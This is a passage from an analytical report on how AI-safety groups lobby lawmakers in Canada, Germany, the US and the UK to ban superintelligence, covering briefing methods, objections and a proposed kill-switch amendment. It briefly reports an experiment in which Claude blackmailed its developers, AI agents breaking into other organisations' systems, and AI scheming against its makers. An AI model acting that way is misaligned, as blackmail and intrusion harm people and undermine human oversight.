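Outsiders have a much harder time judging the quiet work. Much of it has to stay private, and an adviser who gets a good clause into a bill may have to let the senator take all the credit. The published record is therefore lopsided: ControlAI can point to well over a hundred signatories, while a fellow who talked a committee out of a bad idea has nothing to show a donor. But a signature is a smaller achievement than a change to a bill, and the clearest examples of changed text in this section, CAIP's three edits, came from quiet work by an otherwise quite outspoken group.

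Open campaigners can't choose who joins them, a risk that private advice mostly avoids. In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Transformer reported that the suspect had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack unequivocally, but such stories may make lawmakers reluctant to appear beside any group that warns of extinction, even a peaceful one. The open movement was also small. A protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

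The two approaches may help each other. A public campaign can make a moderate proposal look more reasonable, and a friendly staffer can tell campaigners which bill is about to advance. They can also hinder each other if an office treats everyone worried about AI as one group. The former CAIP employee thinks meetings mostly create interest in further meetings, citing Foster, who attended other AI safety events after CAIP's demonstration day. One congressman isn't much evidence, though, and Foster may already have been interested.

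### ControlAI in Canada

ControlAI began in Britain and then tested whether its method would work elsewhere. Canada is the best test so far. Its parliament resembles Britain's, and one employee, the AI researcher Samuel Buteau, has done the work there. Buteau previously worked with Yoshua Bengio at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec.

Buteau held the first meeting in July 2025. Just over nine months later, ControlAI counted more than 120 MPs and senators briefed, 34 of them in February 2026. Buteau gave the latest figures in a post published on 27 November 2026 under the name Ishual, *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* ("xrisk" is short for existential risk). By then Buteau had briefed over 135 lawmakers for at least 30 minutes each, in more than 200 meetings. Those lawmakers made up nearly a third of Canada's parliament, which had roughly 335 MPs and 93 senators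 at the time.

ControlAI's Canadian statement became public in June 2026. Its supporters want Canada to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence, according to ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*. More than 30 lawmakers backed it at launch, and over 40 had by late November, including Liberals, Conservatives and independent senators.

One MP, Martin Champoux, signed on behalf of all the MPs of the Bloc Québécois, a party that runs only in Quebec, and some of them may never have met Buteau. Dividing the 40 supporters by the 135 Canadians briefed gives about 30%, close to the early British rate, but this may overstate how often a briefing led to a signature. AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI* names only 16 of the more than 30 supporters at the launch, and the Bloc's other MPs may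 account for much of the difference. Still, winning over a whole party through one member is a better result than one more signature.

Several Canadian parliamentary committees heard from people who want to stop superintelligence before the statement came out, and ControlAI says its work "led to" these hearings. The House of Commons ethics committee invited ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, for 26 January 2026 (Canadian House of Commons, *Notice of meeting*, 2026). Openparliament.ca lists David Krueger of the Université de Montréal and Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute as witnesses at the committee's next meeting. Connor Leahy, ControlAI's US director, asked a House of Commons committee to prevent the development of superintelligence in Canada. In April, he repeated the warning about extinction to the Senate's transport and communications committee.

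ControlAI deserves some credit here, but "led to" is probably too strong. The ethics committee was working from a motion it had adopted on 17 September 2025, according to the Canadian House of Commons' *Evidence* (2026). That was at most eleven weeks after Buteau's first meeting. The motion covered the challenges of AI and its regulation in general, which a committee responsible for privacy would very likely have studied anyway. Another group, AI Governance and Safety Canada, testified on the same day as Miotti. ControlAI more plausibly influenced whom the committees invited, and so got superintelligence into studies that might have skipped it.

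The industry committee, which also heard from ControlAI, did a much broader study. Giuliani (2026), writing for the disarmament group Mines Action Canada, reports that it covered autonomous weapons and public trust and held its last meeting in June.

The Canadian government hasn't adopted the campaign's position. When asked at a conference in September 2026 whether AI poses an existential risk, AI minister Evan Solomon replied, "We take all the risks seriously," according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). The same day, he announced that Canada and Germany would invest up to $300 million in safe AI through LawZero, Bengio's non-profit. Prime Minister Mark Carney had called that week for a global "technology stability" body. Both steps show concern about AI, but neither would stop anyone from building superintelligence. Bengio had also been warning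 Canadians about the danger long before Buteau began emailing their MPs.

### Germany

Progress has been slower in Germany, where ControlAI too has one employee. In March 2026, it said the number of lawmakers it had briefed in Canada and Germany combined had grown from about 50 to more than 100 in two months. Buteau's 34 meetings in February account for a good part of the increase.

In April 2026 the German version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* had one named supporter, Matthias David Mieves. Its text still called on Canada to negotiate a treaty and invited members of the House of Lords to sign. These trivial mistakes suggest that the German campaign was at an early stage and that ControlAI was copying its method from country to country with little change.

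Like ControlAI, PauseAI Germany is asking Germany for a ban. Its entry in the parliament's lobbying register, *Internationales Abkommen für eine sichere und kontrollierbare Entwicklung fortgeschrittener KI-Systeme* (2026), calls for a ban on superintelligence under international law. States would lift the ban only with broad scientific agreement and strong public support. An agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites would have to approve the training of large AI models. More than 150 German professors signed a milder PauseAI appeal for red lines and binding safety standards, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Wettlauf zur Superintelligenz*.

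The German government's position is milder still. According to the Bundestag's *Bundesregierung will Standards für KI-Sicherheit stärken* (2026), the government told parliament in October 2026 that the safety of powerful AI needs more research, that it is building up its own ability to evaluate advanced models, and that it favours common safety standards.

### ControlAI in the US Congress

The United States matters most to the plan because the leading AI companies are there. ControlAI started briefing Congress in mid-2025 and had reached more than 90 offices by March 2026. It later reported, on its page about its US work, over 100 briefings for members of Congress and staff. That total includes staff, so it can't be compared directly with the Canadian one. CAIP held about four times as many meetings with staff before it closed, but made no progress on its main bill.

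By August 2026 ControlAI had briefed more than 400 lawmakers across the US, the UK, Canada and Germany, according to its *Superintelligent AI*. It did most of this with a very small staff, and had fewer than 15 people in all when it reported its 2025 results. It plans to set up in the remaining G7 countries.

The request to Congress has become more specific. In September 2026, Miotti wrote in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that ControlAI had been sharing a draft bill with offices in both parties. The bill would prohibit superintelligence and leave other AI alone, including AI for defence. ControlAI refuses to support measures that don't address extinction, such as a moratorium on data centres. This keeps its message clear and may reassure Republicans, but it turns away allies who dislike AI for other reasons.

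### How talk in Congress changed

American lawmakers now talk about losing control of AI in a way that would have been surprising in 2024. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes an early sign, a June 2025 hearing of the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, announced a bill that would require AGI to be aligned with human values. Jill Tokuda, another Democrat, asked whether a country that lost control of its AI could create an independent actor the whole world would have to deal with. Dusty Johnson, a Republican, said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members".

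Even so, the hearing was mostly about beating China, and Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that same week. Some opponents of the moratorium used the new language about AI risk to argue for the older cause of states' rights. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, a collection of quotations on the If Anyone Builds It website for a book by two MIRI researchers, includes one from a politician who refused to vote for "skynet and the rise of the machines" by taking power away from the states.

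On 16 April 2026 a House oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on AI and American power. Members raised chatbots handling government data, pornographic fakes, and energy use, and one praised a factory's AI. Eli Crane, a Republican, asked the panel whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, a Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would act before a crisis. This account comes from AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), which the Office of Rep. Dave Min republished. One panellist, Robert Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, told members, "I don't think it's going to kill us," but still wanted the government to fund safety research seriously.

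These two meetings show that members of both parties had become willing to raise the subject in front of colleagues. They don't show that any particular lawmaker changed position, since no member quoted from June 2025 was also quoted from April 2026, and reporters naturally choose the most alarming remarks.

Several groups could claim credit for what members said. CAIP had spent two years meeting staffers before the June 2025 hearing, and was running out of money just before it. At that hearing, Tokuda and Johnson were both responding to testimony from Beall of the AI Policy Network, who was also on the panel in April 2026. ControlAI had only just begun its American briefings in June 2025, so it can hardly have caused much of what members said that month, though it may have influenced what they said later.

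Events also did much to raise lawmakers' concern about AI. At the June hearing, Neal Dunn, a Republican, brought up an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude had blackmailed its developers. At the April roundtable, many members were worried about Mythos, a model that Anthropic had withheld from general release because it was so good at hacking.

Autumn 2026 is the clearest example of events moving Congress faster than any lobbying operation could. On 4 September, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) described lawmakers as preoccupied with other matters, despite a string of incidents in which OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Four days later the researcher Jacob Coxon quit the industry and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* (The Straits Times)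 reports that the chief executives of both companies then agreed that development should slow down. *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* (Hindustan Times) reports that, within days of the resignation, dozens of lawmakers were promoting proposals to regulate AI. *The Curve Bends You*, by the blogger thezvi, also attributes the change to the hacking incident at the AI company Hugging Face, Coxon, and the events around them.

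A policy adviser quoted in the Hindustan Times article said this was the first time most politicians had heard from a researcher, although Bourgon had made a statement to the Senate forum nearly three years earlier. Perhaps a public resignation reached people whom years of statements and meetings had missed, or perhaps they had heard the warning before and hadn't been ready to take it seriously. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026), a former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 was about 50%.

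Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already announced their proposed ban on superintelligence a few days before Coxon resigned. When they introduced it later that month, Sanders credited the country's "most knowledgeable scientists" with developing it, according to Global News' *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. Pressure also came from voters. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest reason for the Democrats' large victory in the November midterms. That month an established think tank, the Center for American Progress, called for a joint committee of both chambers to address the danger of automated AI research.

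Briefings may still have mattered in September. A staffer who had already heard the argument, and perhaps had a draft bill ready, could react to the news faster than one starting from nothing. Testing this would require comparing what briefed offices did that month with what similar offices did without a briefing.

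## How is a lawmaker briefed, from first email to public commitment?

Two advocates have described their meetings in enough detail for others to copy them. García Martínez wrote two posts about ControlAI's British briefings. Orpheus had 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staffers in May and June 2023, while working at the Center for AI Safety, and described them in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a dialogue with hath, another pseudonymous writer.

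Their advice rests on their impressions as practitioners. Neither of them tried one pitch on half the offices and a different pitch on the rest. They recommend what they did because the meetings seemed to go well, but another approach might have worked better.

### Choosing whom to approach

García Martínez first looked for parliamentarians who had already shown an interest in AI. This helped, but it was slow and didn't reach many people, so she began emailing everyone else. More agreed to meet than she expected. She estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she briefed were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for small jobs such as drafting a speech, so a campaign that approached only the well-informed would have missed most of them.

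Approaching every member makes sense for a campaign that collects signatures, because any of them can sign, but a campaign for a bill needs the few offices willing to work on one. In about 10% of the offices Orpheus met, the staffer said the member was very interested and might introduce AI legislation or take a central part in someone else's. Most of the others had no time to work on it.

In Congress, an advocate also has to choose whom to see within an office. Orpheus ranks the staff from most to least influential: chief of staff, legislative director, legislative assistants, legislative correspondents, and interns and fellows. He mostly met legislative assistants and correspondents. The ranking is only a rough guide, since members run their offices as they like and may trust an intern as their expert on AI. PauseAI's volunteers have an easier choice, because they approach their own representative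 and two senators.

Newcomers probably can't learn to brief lawmakers well without some early meetings that go badly. Those meetings could make the whole cause look foolish, so some people think newcomers shouldn't approach lawmakers at all. Before going to Washington, Orpheus consulted 10 to 20 people in AI governance, most of whom had never spoken to a congressional staffer. Several encouraged him, but one fairly prominent person told him not to go. He prepared by role-playing with policymakers he already knew and asking them to be blunt.

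### Getting a meeting

Orpheus sent the same short email to technology staffers en masse. He named his organisation, described its work in a line or two, and mentioned that he was helping to answer a government consultation on AI. The number of replies impressed him, though he doubts he would have got so many on another subject. ChatGPT was about six months old, and staffers were desperate for someone to explain it.

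García Martínez relies more on persistence. She thinks a reply often depends on whose email is at the top of the inbox when the member has a free moment, so one or two unanswered emails don't mean the member isn't interested. Nobody has been angry with her for following up, and some people have thanked her, though anyone she did annoy may have just kept ignoring her. Her one firm rule is never to scold someone for replying late.

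PauseAI tells American volunteers to use the meeting form on the member's website, call if they hear nothing within two weeks, and expect the meeting four to six weeks after the first request, so anyone hoping to influence a vote has to start well before it. The Center for AI Policy, whose staff worked in Washington full time, also met new contacts at happy hours and expert panels. According to Green-Lowe, the panels covered subjects staffers already cared about, such as AI and music, and catastrophic risk came up during the discussions.

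### Preparing

Before meeting a member of the British Parliament, García Martínez searches Hansard, Parliament's official record, for anything the member has said about AI. She also checks the member's current campaigns and position in the party. PauseAI's list of what to check before meeting American lawmakers is similar: committee seats, public statements, cosponsored bills, and the priorities on the member's website.

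The two groups use this research differently. PauseAI advises volunteers to connect AI to what the legislator already cares about, so a member who works on labour might hear about job losses and one who works on defence about malicious use. García Martínez gives every party the same message, because people talk to each other and an advocate who changes the story will lose their trust. PauseAI's approach probably makes the conversation easier, but a member persuaded by the threat to jobs hasn't agreed to anything about superintelligence. A reasonable compromise is to vary the examples but keep the same claim and request.

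Labour and Conservative meetings generally felt less different than García Martínez had expected. Party mattered less than a member's background, such as a computer science degree, earlier work on technology law, or a child in the industry. Orpheus also thinks people are too confident about what Republicans and Democrats believe, since both parties are split on AI.

Advocates need to practise too. García Martínez tries new arguments on staffers first, because they ask more questions than their bosses and are franker about what confused them. She keeps about 80% of the pitch fixed and experiments with the rest.

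### The meeting

García Martínez begins with the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI and hands the member the list of signatories. If she began by claiming herself that AI could cause human extinction, the member would ask how, and she would have to prove it as a stranger from a campaign group. She explains who Hinton and Bengio are, points out the company heads, and lets the member read. Some members are visibly uncomfortable. She tells them she felt the same when she first saw the list and wondered what was worrying these people, which leads into her explanation.

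After this opening, the member may trust the names without understanding the argument. García Martínez tries to prevent this by giving members short phrases that they can repeat to constituents, such as "AI is grown, not built". That phrase also corrects many members' assumption that if an AI deceives someone, an engineer must have programmed it to. Others think an AI would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against its makers, when it would only need to work out that scheming served its goal. Her evidence is experiments by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and newspaper coverage of those experiments.

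The advocate then argues that AI companies should have to demonstrate safety, just as engineers have to show that a bridge can carry several times its expected load and drug companies have to test a medicine before selling it. Most members follow this easily, though the conversation can get sidetracked into a discussion of bridges. The comparison makes the principle persuasive, but engineers know how to test a bridge, while nobody knows what test would show that a superintelligence was safe. Requiring proof of safety would therefore amount to a ban on superintelligence for now, and an honest advocate should tell the member so.

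Orpheus began by asking staffers whether they had questions, though most preferred him to start. He presented loss of control as one item on a longer list of dangers and rarely made it the main point, which he now thinks was a mistake. In a later comment on the dialogue, he says offices need a clear account of how an AI could escape its makers' control, and of why the usual American policy of developing a dangerous technology before anyone else wouldn't help, but no longer need to hear that AI matters for national security. He also advises arguing from American interests, because officials will judge any treaty by them.

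PauseAI divides its half-hour meeting into five minutes for introductions, ten for the problem and a solution, five for the ask, and ten for asking the staffer about the member's views. The volunteer also tells a personal story, such as a parent's fear for a child. *Meeting Cheat Sheet* (Torres, 2026) has the advocate present for 22 minutes in the same kind of meeting, leaving eight for the staffer's questions, the ask and a request for introductions. PauseAI's plan looks better because a staffer who has listened for 22 minutes has had little chance to raise doubts, and the advocate has learned almost nothing about the office.

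García Martínez learned from a colleague not to rush meetings. An MP once offered them coffee when the meeting had already started late and the queue was long. She declined, but her colleague accepted and later explained that people who have time only for their talking points look as if they want to sell something and leave. García Martínez also advises admitting ignorance outside one's field, since members meet confident people all day. She takes notes discreetly, because she once wrote so frantically that a parliamentarian became uneasy.

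### The ask

After a member interrupted her to ask what they could do, García Martínez began mentioning next steps much earlier in her meetings. In Britain, the first request is usually for a signature. ControlAI publishes supporters' names, and its Canadian *Campaign Statement* asks MPs and senators if they would be happy to have their "name and face" on the page.

Many American staffers asked Orpheus for draft legislation, a short version of his licensing proposal written like a bill. He had none. He had co-written a response to the consultation that ran to more than 20 pages, and halfway through the trip he began bringing a one-page summary. If he did it again, he would bring a draft bill, the summary and business cards. This fits the idea of lobbying as free labour. A staffer can't commit the member to a position on the spot, but can take a draft back to the office and start editing it.

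Staffers also want to know who else supports the policy. One of the most common questions in Green-Lowe's meetings was what another group thought of it, since offices prefer to back bills with a good chance of passing. Advocates can answer if they have already spoken to the companies, the unions and the other campaigners.

PauseAI's sample script contains a single request, but *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* (2026), a volunteer's account of PauseAI's lobbying in Washington, describes three: a treaty with China to halt frontier AI, public statements on extinction risk, and support for a bill called the AI Risk Evaluation Act. Torres also makes three, ranging from a classified briefing for the member to an international ban. A longer list improves the odds that the office will agree to something, but it also lets the staffer pick the easiest item and feel finished. An advocate with several requests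 should at least know which one matters most. García Martínez advises holding firm on the essential parts of a policy and giving way on minor details.

She then tries to ask whether any colleague might be interested, and asks for an introduction if that person is hard to reach. This takes almost no effort, and a member is more likely to answer a colleague than a stranger.

### After the meeting

PauseAI's volunteers send thanks and repeat their request straight after the meeting. They write again two weeks later to ask about progress, and may request a second meeting after four weeks or more. They also leave a two-page summary. *AI Safety Briefing* (Torres, 2026) uses four pages, which is a lot for someone who, by Orpheus's estimate, has 100 other priorities.

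Groups differ in how often they return to the same office. The Center for AI Policy met most of the staffers responsible for AI about once a quarter. ControlAI's García Martínez had held just over 150 meetings by February 2026, and 140 of them were first briefings, so ControlAI put most of its meeting time into reaching new people. ControlAI's approach builds a list quickly, while the Center's regular meetings are better suited to following a bill through its stages, when an office needs help repeatedly.

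ControlAI then asks its supporters to do more. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* describes a funnel from outreach to briefing, signature, public statement and parliamentary action. By December 2025, some MPs were calling in debates and newspaper articles for superintelligence to be prohibited, and asking about extinction in committee. Alex Sobel's amendment on emergency shutdowns followed in March.

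Starting with a small request makes it easier for a cautious member to take part, and it shows ControlAI who is willing to do more. But the British statement asks for binding regulation of the most powerful AI, while the later conversations are about prohibition. A member may support regulation but oppose a ban, so a signature on the statement shouldn't count as support for one.

### Objections and replies

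The staffer who told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes" held a fairly common view at the time. People who have seen only clumsy chatbots find it hard to imagine AI taking over anything. García Martínez answers with examples of alarming behaviour, and jokes that a robot doing a backflip persuades people better than any pitch. The objection is less convincing now. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that by September 2026 members of both parties were floating proposals over fears that developers would lose control of their models.

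**"The companies are hyping their product."** A good reply is to point to people who, like Hinton, gave something up to speak. IAPP relays a Semafor report that senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were drafting a safety bill, in large part because of Jacob Coxon's resignation. Torres replies instead that executives who wanted investment would play the danger down, but this is a weaker argument because a product powerful enough to frighten its makers might attract investors.

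Torres handles disagreement among experts worse. The card tells advocates to say that experts disagree only about whether the risk is 10% or 50%, and about how soon, but many experts put it far below 10%. A staffer who knows of one will wonder what else on the card is wrong. The card also mislabels García Martínez's British briefings as "congressional", which the staffer might notice.

The Conservative MP Gabriel Hardy raised a version of the objection **"If we slow down, China will win"** in the Canadian House of Commons' *Evidence of meeting #20 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics* (2025), when he asked Alfour whether other countries would take the lead if Canada stopped. Alfour had 20 seconds to answer before the chair moved on, and said that no country can control a superintelligence, so any country that builds one endangers itself. This is a good reply for anyone who accepts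 that nobody could control such a system, but a lawmaker who thinks China might manage it would still have a strong reason to keep racing.

In Green-Lowe's more careful version of the argument, racing is the right choice only if a reckless project would produce an AI that shared its makers' values and China is so close behind that three extra weeks of testing would cost America the lead. He considers this combination much less likely than China having the sense to hold back. The argument is strong when the request is for three weeks of testing, but it doesn't help someone asking for a 20-year ban, because that would give China plenty of time to catch up.

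An advocate of a ban therefore has to argue that China would sign a treaty and keep to it. García Martínez's published answer is that a race is neither desirable nor inevitable, which is little evidence of what Beijing would do. Connor Leahy of ControlAI reminded the Canadian committee that in 1987 the superpowers signed both a nuclear arms treaty and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. Torres cites the START nuclear treaty as proof that cooperation worked during the Cold War, but START was signed months before the Soviet Union collapsed and took effect three years after the collapse. Leahy's examples are better because they show that rivals can make such deals, though they don't show that inspectors could catch a hidden AI project.

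**"We have more urgent problems."** The lawyer Antoine Guilmain made this case well in the Canadian House of Commons' *Evidence of meeting #19 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics* (2025). He said he couldn't define superintelligence, and he doubted that lawmakers should put a moratorium on something undefined when AI was already affecting hiring and justice. Malo Bourgon of MIRI answered that "we're allowed to have many problems at once". That is true, but a parliament has limited time and has to drop some of them. Torres argues more usefully that companies expect human-level AI in two or three years and that international agreements take longer than that to negotiate. But this argument relies on forecasts from companies that the lawmaker may suspect of hype.

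Bourgon didn't answer the point about definition. The usual definitions compare an AI with human abilities, but an inspector can't make that comparison before the system exists. The practical answer is to regulate something measurable. In 2025 García Martínez proposed a licence for any model whose training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. That gives inspectors a clear threshold, though it also covers models that nobody would call superintelligent.

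**"People always panic about new technology."** Hardy recalled that scientists once expected anyone travelling in a car at 100 km an hour to die. Bourgon conceded that many past warnings had been wrong, but said that nuclear weapons had turned out to be real and that a machine able to automate the work of automation differs in kind from earlier inventions. This is about as good as a short answer can be. It gives the lawmaker a reason to look at the evidence rather than rely on the record of past scares, though it doesn't establish that AI is dangerous.

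**"We couldn't even regulate social media."** Some members tell García Martínez that a state unable to get videos of suicides off the internet has no hope of controlling something as powerful as AI. She replies that this is why governments should act before companies release the technology. Her reply addresses the worry about being too late, but not the worry that governments are incompetent, because a parliament that failed with social media may fail again however early it starts.

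An advocate briefing a lawmaker needs examples of regulation that worked. Torres lists biological weapons, chemical weapons and ozone-destroying chemicals. The ozone example is the most convincing, although industry could make substitutes for those chemicals. Biological weapons are a poor choice, since the Soviet Union signed the convention against them and then ran a huge secret programme.

A few members are too optimistic instead. One told García Martínez that if a company were building something unacceptably risky, its board would stop it. She asks such members whether boards always prevent harm, and most soon see the problem. Torres adds that OpenAI's board tried to slow the company down and was overruled within days. The board did dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, and he was back within a week, but its stated reason was that he hadn't been consistently candid with it. An advocate who tells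 the story accurately can still use it to show how weak a board can be.

### Politeness or agreement?

Lawmakers and their staffers are polite to advocates even when a meeting wasted their time, so García Martínez and Orpheus disregard compliments and look at what people do afterwards. Green-Lowe warns that getting the meeting isn't evidence of agreement either, since even an unwelcome group can usually see a junior correspondent once or twice. The responses below run roughly from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

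| Response | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Thanks, praise, or a note written at a key moment | Good manners, or a passing interest |
| An introduction to a colleague | Some goodwill, though it can also be a way of passing the visitor on |
| Questions weeks later, or a meeting with the legislative director | The subject has stayed on the office's list |
| A signature on a public statement | The lawmaker will risk some embarrassment |
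| A draft bill sent for comment, or an invitation to propose text | The office is working on the issue and values the advocate's help |
| An accepted edit, a tabled amendment or a sponsored bill | The lawmaker has spent time and political capital |

Signatures vary a lot in how much commitment or risk they involve. Signing an early day motion, in effect a list of MPs who support a sentiment, takes very little commitment, as does joining one of Parliament's all-party groups. Endorsing a statement about extinction was riskier, at least for the first few who did it.

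Many staffers told Orpheus that they were worried about extinction and glad someone was working on it, but had no plans to work on it themselves. Some offices sent him drafts, and staffers introduced him to two members of Congress. By the end he counted about four staffers, or 6–8% of his meetings, who cared a lot and were well placed to move a bill. He believes finding them was probably most of what the trip achieved. García Martínez's higher rate of one signature for every three lawmakers isn't directly comparable, because she was counting people willing to sign a statement rather than people who might help to pass a law.

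## What did the campaign in the UK Parliament achieve?

ControlAI has got further in Britain than anywhere else. By 5 May 2026, 125 lawmakers had signed its statement, 93 of them at Westminster (split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords) and 32 in the devolved legislatures. These figures come from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, which lgonza and a co-author published in June 2026. About three ControlAI employees did the parliamentary work, and they started with no contacts in Parliament.

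The statement is milder than the campaign behind it. It says that specialised AI helps growth and public services, and it calls only for the binding regulation that the government had already promised, not a ban. A Labour MP could therefore sign it simply because they wanted the government to keep that promise.

lgonza and the co-author say the signatories make up about 8.9% of all parliamentarians, which is a bit too high. If 125 people are 8.9% of the total, the total is about 1,400, roughly the size of Westminster alone. So the calculation seems to include the 32 devolved signatories but leave out their colleagues. Counting only the 93 at Westminster gives 6.6%. That is still a lot for a new subject. When the campaign began, the US congressman Ted Lieu was the only sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on extinction from AI, according to the same comparison.

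ControlAI also credits its supporters with two debates in the House of Lords. Lord Hunt, who secured the debate of 29 January 2026, thanked the group in his speech, so it has a good claim to some credit for that one. Such debates press ministers to answer but don't change the law. According to the Lords' official record, the government said on 26 January, in reply to an oral question, that people still disagreed about what superintelligence was and whether anyone could build it. By May, the committee that allots backbenchers' debating time had approved a further debate for MPs.

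### Did the list snowball?

ControlAI argues that a public list makes the next signature easier to get. If so, the list should grow faster as it gets longer. It had about 20 names in March 2025 and more than 110 by January 2026, the last month covered by the results Andrea published.

| Period | New signatories | Months | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to March 2025 | about 20 | 4 | 5 |
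| April 2025 to January 2026 | about 90 | 10 | 9 |
| February to early May 2026 | about 15 | 3 | 5 |

The choice of starting date affects only the first row. lgonza and Andrea both use December 2024 as the start, but other accounts give September or November, which would lower the rate in that row to three or four a month.

Sign-ups sped up during 2025 and then slowed. The list grew from 20 names to 110 in ten months, or about 19% a month. If it had kept growing at that rate, it would have passed 180 by early May. It doesn't seem to have grown much after that either. After Andy Burnham's government took office in July, Sobel still described a coalition of "over 125" parliamentarians.

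ControlAI may have already won over the lawmakers who were easiest to persuade. Its staff were also busy with an amendment that spring. Members in Scotland and Wales were occupied with the elections there on 7 May, and some of the 32 signatories from the devolved legislatures may have lost their seats in those elections, two days after lgonza's count. The 2024 general election reduced the Conservative Environment Network, a much older campaign, from over 130 MPs to 49.

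### How many signatures came from meetings?

ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings by May 2026. About 48.5% of the lawmakers who weren't already supporters when they met its staff later signed. Multiplying the two figures gives about 78 signatures at most, so at least 47 of the 125 signatories, nearly four in ten, must have signed for a reason other than a meeting. Some signed by email, and others had signed before their meeting. lgonza attributes another five to ten to emails from ControlAI's subscribers.

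Meetings probably produced fewer than 78 signatures, because some were follow-ups and some were with staffers. García Martínez had held about 150 meetings by February, of which 126 were first briefings with parliamentarians. If the same proportion applies to all 160, meetings produced about 65 signatures, or just over half.

Getting signatures by email is fine and costs much less than a meeting. But a donor who divides 125 signatures by 160 meetings will expect nearly 0.8 signatures from each extra meeting, when ControlAI's own rate suggests fewer than 0.5.

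The sign-up rate has risen over time. García Martínez reported that about one lawmaker in three (about 23 people) had signed after her first 70 or so briefings. ControlAI then gained about 55 more signatures from the next 90 meetings, a rate of about 60%, to reach 78 after 160 meetings. Some of those later signatures probably came from lawmakers who were briefed early and took months to decide. The advocates may also have become more persuasive, or lawmakers may find it easier to join a list of 100 colleagues than a list of five. The last explanation would be a kind of snowball effect, even though total sign-ups slowed.

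### The emergency shutdown amendment

Alex Sobel, a ControlAI supporter, tabled his amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, new clause 12 (NC12), on 18 March 2026. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists 11 other MPs backing it: seven Labour, two Conservative, one Plaid Cymru and one independent. One of the Conservatives, George Freeman, is a former science minister.

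NC12 would have let the government make regulations allowing a minister to shut down a data centre, or the AI running in it, in an emergency. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that something had compromised an important computer network, that an AI system had caused or contributed to it, and that the result was a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days, and the operator could go to the High Court. Data centres would have to install the necessary equipment and rehearse a shutdown regularly.

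Andrea Miotti of ControlAI said the clause would also help if the government believed someone was developing superintelligence in Britain, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. The clause's text doesn't seem to support this, because its definition of an emergency covers only AI that a data centre has made available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services. That would apparently exclude a company's unreleased model, and a superintelligence would presumably start out as one.

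ControlAI also emphasised that NC12 could make superintelligence a legally defined term for the first time. The definition appears only in a list of dangers that ministers would have to cover in a report every six months, and the shutdown power doesn't depend on it. Still, the reports would have given campaigners official statements on superintelligence to quote.

MPs debated NC12 on 16 June, together with dozens of other proposed changes. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) gives NC12's full text and shows that Sobel spoke. MPs never voted on it. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists the three amendments that went to a vote that day. All three lost, and the most popular, on sharing information with countries that can't guarantee a fair trial, lost by 246 votes to 162. NC12 had 12 declared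 supporters. MPs would almost certainly have defeated it, with a couple of hundred on record against it, so not putting it to a vote was probably sensible.

Peers then revived the idea in the House of Lords. Mondaq describes amendments that would give a minister "last resort" powers to switch off data centres or AI systems posing a catastrophic risk. This description is so close to the wording of NC12 that the peers very likely worked from it.

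The government rejected the new version too. The Cabinet Office told BBC News that the UK could not "simply turn AI off", and that blocking access would not stop people from developing or misusing AI elsewhere. This is true, but the proposal was about emergencies in British data centres, where a switch could help. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reports a better objection, that British firms would still depend too much on foreign technology.

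The cyber bill was still before Parliament at the start of December, so the Lords amendment still had a slim chance of becoming law. Even if peers passed it, the government could use its Commons majority to remove it.

On 19 October, ministers tabled an amendment meant to help the government understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. ControlAI deserves little credit for it, because although the reports required by NC12 had a similar purpose, another amendment in the June debate was closer. That amendment would have required the national cyber incident team to send the AI Security Institute technical details of incidents involving AI within 72 hours.

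### The bill to ban superintelligence

Sobel's next attempt, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, was much more ambitious. The bill would make it a crime to develop, deploy or operate superintelligence. A person convicted could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and the court would normally have to order the model destroyed.

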